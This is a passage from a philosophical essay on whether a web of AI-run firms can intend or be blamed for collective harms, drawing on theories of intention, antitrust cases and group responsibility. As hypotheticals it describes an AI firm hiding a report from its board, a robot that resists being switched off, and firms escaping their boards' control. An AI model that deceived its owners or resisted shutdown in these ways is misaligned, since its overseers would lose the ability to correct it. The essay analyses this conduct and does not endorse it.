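Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, argues in a comment posted as tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the decisive choices better than particular agents do. He would therefore ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether the industry is likely to capture its regulators, before asking what any one firm will do. He expects multipolar failure to come from particular kinds of market failure, which may call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Critch, however, mentions antitrust law as one reason boards can't agree to slow down. Both could be right, since firms can sign a contract to produce less either to limit pollution or to raise prices, and a regulator would have to permit the first kind of contract and forbid the second.

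A program explanation holds only for some range of changes, though. Boiling water cracks a thin flask whichever molecules the water contains, but it doesn't crack a steel one. Critch changes the details of his story three times and reaches the same ending, but he wrote all the versions, so they illustrate the claim without testing it. Christiano cares about a different change, replacing every disloyal firm with a loyal one, which he thinks would almost certainly prevent the disaster. Critch thinks the disaster could still happen because the boards would fail to reach an agreement. They disagree about how far the outcome is independent of who the firms are. The lake example supports Critch if the owners can't make a binding deal, and Christiano if they can.

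### Who comes out ahead?

Something can explain an outcome without gaining from it. The temperature of the water explains why the glass cracked, but the temperature had no advantage over the glass. The process that Critch describes passes the test of swapping its members even though it isn't an agent, so we can cite it as the reason people lost without supposing that it gained from their loss.

The winners, if there are any, are firms or people. If the firms are disloyal, each has power over the resources it has taken from its owners. If they are loyal and the harm falls on the 900 other residents, each of the 100 owners separately has an advantage of a familiar sort. If all 100 owners end at −2, no one is ahead, though an outsider counting factories might think the firms were doing very well.

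The firms do have some abilities only jointly, as the two power companies do when they could black out a city together. A government that checked only whether each firm was harmless would miss such an ability. But the ability to black out the city still belongs to those two companies, because the pair is not a third party that could use it if they didn't.

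## Can the web intend anything?

When people say that AI-run firms are pushing humanity aside, they may mean only that it is happening, or they may mean that somebody intends it. Only if somebody intends it would anyone have a reason to persist if the harm turned out to be avoidable.

### Ends, plans and side effects

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued, in Fourie's summary, that an action is intentional if a particular sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and the agent's reasons for acting answer that question. Suppose somebody asks why a steel firm is pumping water from a river. The firm needs to cool its furnaces to fill its orders, and it wants to fill them for the profit. The falling level of the river is not among these reasons, even if the firm has known about it all along.

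Michael Bratman, another philosopher, studied what an intention does once an agent has formed it. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarizes his view, a desire only describes a state the agent may prefer, while an intention commits the agent to a course of action. An agent with an intention doesn't reconsider every option at every moment. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), Bratman also holds that an intention screens out others that conflict with it, that agents track whether they are succeeding, and that they need not intend every side effect they expect. For example, a firm that intends to open a mill in May won't promise the engineers it needs to another site that month, and it will find a new builder if the first one is late. It may expect the mill to be noisy, but it won't buy louder machines if the ones it has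 turn out to be quiet.

According to *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, an agent can intend one thing without intending another that it knows to be equivalent. For example, a firm may intend only to buy the last farm in a valley, even though it knows that this is equivalent to ending farming there. This helps explain why intention is hard to formalise. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers have no agreed formal definition of it, and that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to find one the road to hell.

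### A test for what an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that is precise enough to apply to software. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

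In symbols, let π be the policy that the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intended Y if, for some alternative,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The second condition deals with cases like that of a woman who donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax. She wouldn't donate for any one of these benefits alone, so she intends all three together. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but that isn't among her reasons, and the condition leaves it out.

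Two steel firms can do the same thing to a river with different intentions. Suppose each firm is on a different river and can either pump it dry or recycle water. The first firm earns 10 by pumping and 7 by recycling. The second has old pumps, so it earns only 6 by pumping and 7 by recycling. But if its river runs dry, a rival downstream will close, which is worth another 5 to the firm.

| | First firm | Second firm |
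|---|---|---|
| Pumps, and the river runs dry | 10 | 11 |
| Recycles, and the river keeps flowing | 7 | 7 |
| Recycles, but the river runs dry anyway | 7 | 12 |

If the river were certain to run dry anyway, the second firm would rather recycle than pump, so it intends to dry up the river. The first firm would keep pumping, so it doesn't intend this, although it knows the river will run dry.

By this test, agents also intend the means to their ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that can fetch coffee only if it acquires beans, runs the espresso machine and keeps anyone from switching it off first. It intends all of these steps. Similarly, an AI-run firm that hid a report from its board so that the board wouldn't cancel an expansion would intend to keep its owners from interfering.

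The test captures what lawyers call direct intent. A broader notion, indirect intent, covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Under that notion, Bob intends to destroy the car and both firms intend to dry up their rivers.

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that relies on behaviour alone, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. When they told the language model GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised them to chew an aspirin. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. But the method can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user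 claimed to know already how to make it. Taken naively, this would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

Groups raise a harder problem, because on this definition an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that it believes it can't influence. That is sensible for the weather, but it gives a strange result for a firing squad. If ten people are each certain that the other nine will hit the prisoner, each believes their own shot won't change whether he dies, so none of them intentionally kills him. Ward and colleagues model a single decision and leave the extension to several decisions for later work.

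### What the firms intend and what nobody intends

In the earlier example, a thousand firms each earn 10 by pumping one unit from the same river, which runs dry if they pump more than 900 units in total. Every firm would still pump if the river were certain to run dry anyway. Each firm intends to sell its steel and foresees the loss of the river, but that loss isn't part of any firm's plan.

In other cases, somebody intended each part of the result. Each of the thousand firms might intend to keep its own board from interfering, for the same reason that the coffee robot resists being switched off. If they all succeed, people no longer control any of them. But no firm has to intend that the others escape too, and a firm might prefer its rivals to go on waiting for slow human boards. Each firm could therefore have taken control from people on purpose without the web as a whole having intended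 it.

The behavioural test gives a strange result when we apply it to the whole web. Suppose a tin mine closes and the government guarantees every buyer tin from a stockpile at the old price. Other mines that were about to expand no longer have a reason to. The web has changed its behaviour because the outcome was guaranteed, so it seems to have intended to keep buyers supplied. Ward and colleagues accept that a very broad range of systems may have intent under their behavioural definition, and say that the definition is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. We don't need to ascribe any intention to the web here, because each mining company intended to sell tin and the guarantee removed its customers. The test also doesn't find the intention that people fear, since the web would keep pumping exactly as before if we guaranteed that the river would run dry.

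The web does have something like Bratman's tracking of success, since other firms may take over if one stops pumping. But this lasts only as long as pumping pays. If the price of steel collapsed when the river was half empty, the pumps would stop, whereas an agent that intended to empty the river would keep pumping. The web also has no screen against incompatible plans, so the robot maker can expand while its only motor supplier closes.

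A newer measure could obscure these differences. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) scores a system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition (starting tasks by itself), commitment over time, and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels, with level 3 starting at 3.0. The paper's example of level 3 is an imaginary system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer with little supervision. The index is an unvalidated proposal for deciding how closely to supervise AI systems, not a theory of groups. If someone applied it to a group anyway, four perfect scores and a zero for foresight would average 3.2 and put the group at level 3, even though a group that can't anticipate any result can't be aiming at one.

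### Functions and regular results

Competition can produce something that looks like purpose. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is why animals have hearts. A business practice can acquire a function this way without anyone choosing it. If firms whose software approves payments without a human signature outgrow the rest because the practice saves time, and the practice spreads as a result, then saving time is its function.

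The practice also removes people from decisions, but this may be only a side effect, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood. Removing people would be a function of the practice only if the practice had spread because it removed them, for example because firms without human staff had nobody to report them to the police.

Even then, the practice's function would not be an intention. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which leads them to the sea on a dark beach, but beside a lit hotel they keep crawling towards the car park. An animal that intended to reach the sea, and understood where it was, would turn round. Likewise, a firm that intended its rule on payments to save time would drop the rule when it learned that signatures had become instant. A practice that only has a function can persist until the firms using it lose out to others.

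The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer offered another substitute in his maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. The maxim is a useful check on mission statements. If an inspectorate never closes a dangerous factory, citizens should discount its claim to protect the public. As a definition, though, it makes every regular result a purpose, so using up bandages and losing some patients would count as purposes of a hospital. It would also erase the difference between the two steel firms, and with it the useful prediction that a subsidy for recycling equipment is much more likely to win over the first firm than the second.

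### How firms could share an intention

Firms could intend something together without first becoming a group agent. Bratman's standard example is two people who paint a house. Each intends that they paint it together, and that both their intentions bring this about. Their detailed plans fit together, so one doesn't insist on red while the other insists on blue, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Fourie notes that Bratman builds shared agency from such individual plans without assuming a group mind.

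Margaret Gilbert thinks that acting together also requires a joint commitment that makes the participants a "plural subject" distinct from each of them. If two people are walking together and one strides off without a word, the other is entitled to complain, because neither can cancel the commitment alone.

A robot maker and a motor supplier that design a new machine together could meet either account. But an intention shared by two firms needn't extend to their other partners. If the robot maker also has a project with a builder, the motor supplier may never have heard of the builder, and the three share no plan. A web could contain thousands of such pairs and still have no intention that all its firms share.

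The firms would have to do much more to share an intention to keep governments from regaining control. On Bratman's account, each firm would have to intend that they do this together, adjust its plans to the others', and know that the others were doing the same. On Gilbert's account, each would have to make clear to the others that it was ready to commit to the goal jointly. Running identical software wouldn't be enough, because copies can have different goals.

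AI-run firms might find it easier than human firms to form a shared intention. Suppose every firm publicly pledged to keep supplying any other firm that a government tried to close, and planned its stocks accordingly. The firms would then share an intention on most accounts, though the pledge would give them no way to settle any other question. A regulator looking for a shared intention should therefore look for pledges and messages like these, not just growing trade.

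### What one company knows and intends

Courts have to ascribe intentions every day. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that judges distinguish a premeditated crime from a harm that a sleepwalker causes by accident. This distinction may be harder to apply to a company, whose staff may each see only part of what it does.

Peter French, an American philosopher, located a company's intentions in its internal decision structure, which consists of an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions. As Fourie explains, this structure combines what individuals intend and do into a corporate decision, so we can redescribe their separate acts as something the company meant to do. An AI-run firm could have such a structure, with one system buying materials, another setting prices, and a rule about which prevails. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always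 originate in a corporation's members, while the corporation only carries out and shapes their intentions. If a firm had no human members, a critic could say that its actions originate in its software, but the intention would still be inside one firm.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court considered what a company knows when each employee knows only some of the facts. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The law required a report of every cash withdrawal above $10,000, and the bank filed none. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies divide up knowledge, and that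 they shouldn't be able to plead ignorance just because no single employee knew everything.

Critics object that combining employees' knowledge can convict a company of a state of mind that nobody had. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in the 1990s that the case was about a bank that had avoided finding out. In 2010 another appeals court, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, refused to add up the innocent knowledge of several employees to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The critics have the better argument when the charge is fraud, because employees in different offices can each make an honest but incomplete statement without anyone planning to deceive. Their argument is weaker when a company has a duty to combine what its employees know and doesn't try.

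None of this extends easily to a web. The bank had a duty to report and could have told its tellers to pass on what they saw. Competing firms have no general duty to combine what they know, and if they exchange plans for prices and output, prosecutors may treat the exchange as evidence of a cartel.

### Parallel prices and shared software

American competition law bans agreements that restrain trade, and a prosecutor has to show what *Operational Agency* (2026) calls a "meeting of the minds" among competitors. Parallel behaviour alone isn't enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a claim that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories, because the plaintiffs had mainly described parallel conduct and each company could have had its own reasons for staying put. Two petrol stations on the same road may charge the same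 price because each can read the other's sign. The lawyer Donald Turner defended this rule in the 1960s by arguing that a court can't sensibly order a seller to ignore what its rivals are likely to do.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that sellers may therefore legally reach the prices an explicit agreement would have given them, as long as they do so by other means. This leaves a large gap in the law for pricing programs that learn to punish price cuts without communicating.

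Software that many competitors use is a harder case. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its pricing software helped landlords coordinate rent increases on millions of apartments. According to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), the department didn't claim that any landlord had explicitly agreed to fix prices. Private plaintiffs similarly argued that the landlords had handed their decisions on rent and supply to "a common decision maker", which would make RealPage the hub of a conspiracy and the landlords its spokes. In 2023 a judge allowed the claims about ordinary apartment blocks to go ahead and dismissed those about student housing. *Operational Agency* adds that RealPage's "pricing advisors" allegedly discouraged landlords from departing from its recommendations.

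Using the same program isn't enough by itself to give firms a shared intention. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), an appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. By then, the plaintiffs had dropped their argument that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. Both outcomes depend on what passes between the firms, which also distinguishes a shared intention from a common habit.

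Legislators have begun to regulate pricing programs, and researchers to propose regulations, without settling what anyone intended. New York has passed an act on landlords' use of algorithmic pricing, which *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) lists among its references. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a proposal under which regulators would require programs that provably reach competitive prices. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes changing the rewards that programs receive while they learn, so that they don't learn to keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other. This greatly reduced collusion in its tests, which simulated markets where sellers compete on price or output. These methods suit a web of firms better than looking for conspirators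 does, but they work only where a regulator can inspect or replace the programs.

### Who answers for the total?

If nobody intended the river to run dry, perhaps nobody is to blame. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, compares two disasters. In 1987 a car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. In the other disaster, which is imaginary, pedestrians converge in a way nobody could have foreseen and cause a stampede, although nobody has done anything wrong. List thinks the ferry company itself could be responsible for the sinking if it could judge right and wrong, had the relevant information and was free to choose. The pedestrians as a group meet none of these conditions. He also warns against arguing that some group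 must be responsible wherever individual blame falls short, because sometimes there may be nobody to blame.

A web that dries up a river falls between these cases. Like the pedestrians, it can't judge or choose anything, but its members, unlike the pedestrians, may have known for years what was coming. List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a responsibility gap exists only where some agent, however minimal, has done the thing in question. By that definition the web leaves no gap of its own, and the question of responsibility is about its firms.

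None of the thousand firms made a difference on its own, since the river would have run dry with 999. If we blamed only firms that made a difference, we could blame none of them. List notes the same problem with a majority vote that passes by a wide margin, and suggests a better test, which is whether a contribution was a necessary part of some set of contributions sufficient for the result. Any 901 firms are enough to dry up the river, and each of them is necessary to that set, so every firm contributed.

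Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to act. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) discusses a version of her case in which strangers on a subway train watch a bully beat somebody up. No passenger could safely stop him alone, but two could together. Held required that the right action be obvious to a reasonable person, a condition quoted in CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021). She held that if such a collection is responsible, so is every member, perhaps in different proportions. This doesn't follow for an organised group, because the group includes its method of deciding as well as its members.

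Schmid objects that one passenger might have begged the others to help and been refused. She belongs to the collection that failed, yet she did nothing wrong. In his view, the failure is still the passengers' own if they were jointly aware of what was happening, but the blame falls on those who refused. We could treat a firm the same way if it proposed a limit on pumping and no other firm agreed. But the firms would first need to be jointly aware of the pumping, for example through a public gauge on the river and open records of who was pumping. In a web where no firm can see the total amount pumped, Schmid's condition isn't met.

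The philosopher Sara Chant goes further and holds that a collection can be responsible when none of its members is. Schmid describes her example, in which three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child by pooling their last sips of water, but nobody can safely lower a gun. Competing firms may offer a similar excuse, since a firm that holds back alone may go bankrupt. Their excuse is weaker, because a firm risks its business rather than its life, and because firms can usually negotiate safely. Marion Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective*, denies that responsibility always requires a moral agent, a condition she regards as distinctly Kantian. However, she applies her alternative to corporations, clubs and nation states, all far more organised than a web.

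In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List proposes deciding in advance who will be responsible if an AI system causes harm, so that nobody escapes a penalty because "the algorithm did it". Regulators would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system could bear responsibility itself or its legal representatives had accepted full responsibility. Where neither is realistic, owners and operators could face strict liability, which means paying for any harm whether or not they were at fault.

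A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, rejects both parts of this. Requiring AI systems to be moral agents could keep useful ones off the market, such as a program that diagnoses illness better than doctors do, even though regulators could check its performance directly. And if we accept that nobody is fully to blame, it is unjust to make someone bear the full cost. For medical AI, the reply argues instead for no-fault insurance, which compensates the injured without blaming anyone.

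Under the reply, responsibility can transfer in one way: people who have agreed to answer for a company answer for what it produces. This covers an AI-run firm, since somebody has to register it and can accept liability as a condition of doing so. Nobody has registered the web, and making one firm pay for all the harm to the river would be arbitrary, which is the concern behind the reply.

A no-fault fund could fill this gap if every firm paid into it for each unit it pumped. At 2 a unit, each firm would still keep 8 and go on pumping, and the fund would collect 2,000 for people whose taps had run dry. At 11 a unit, no firm would pump and there would be nobody to compensate. The lower charge may be enough where money can make up for the harm, but in Critch's story the people with a claim on the fund are dead.
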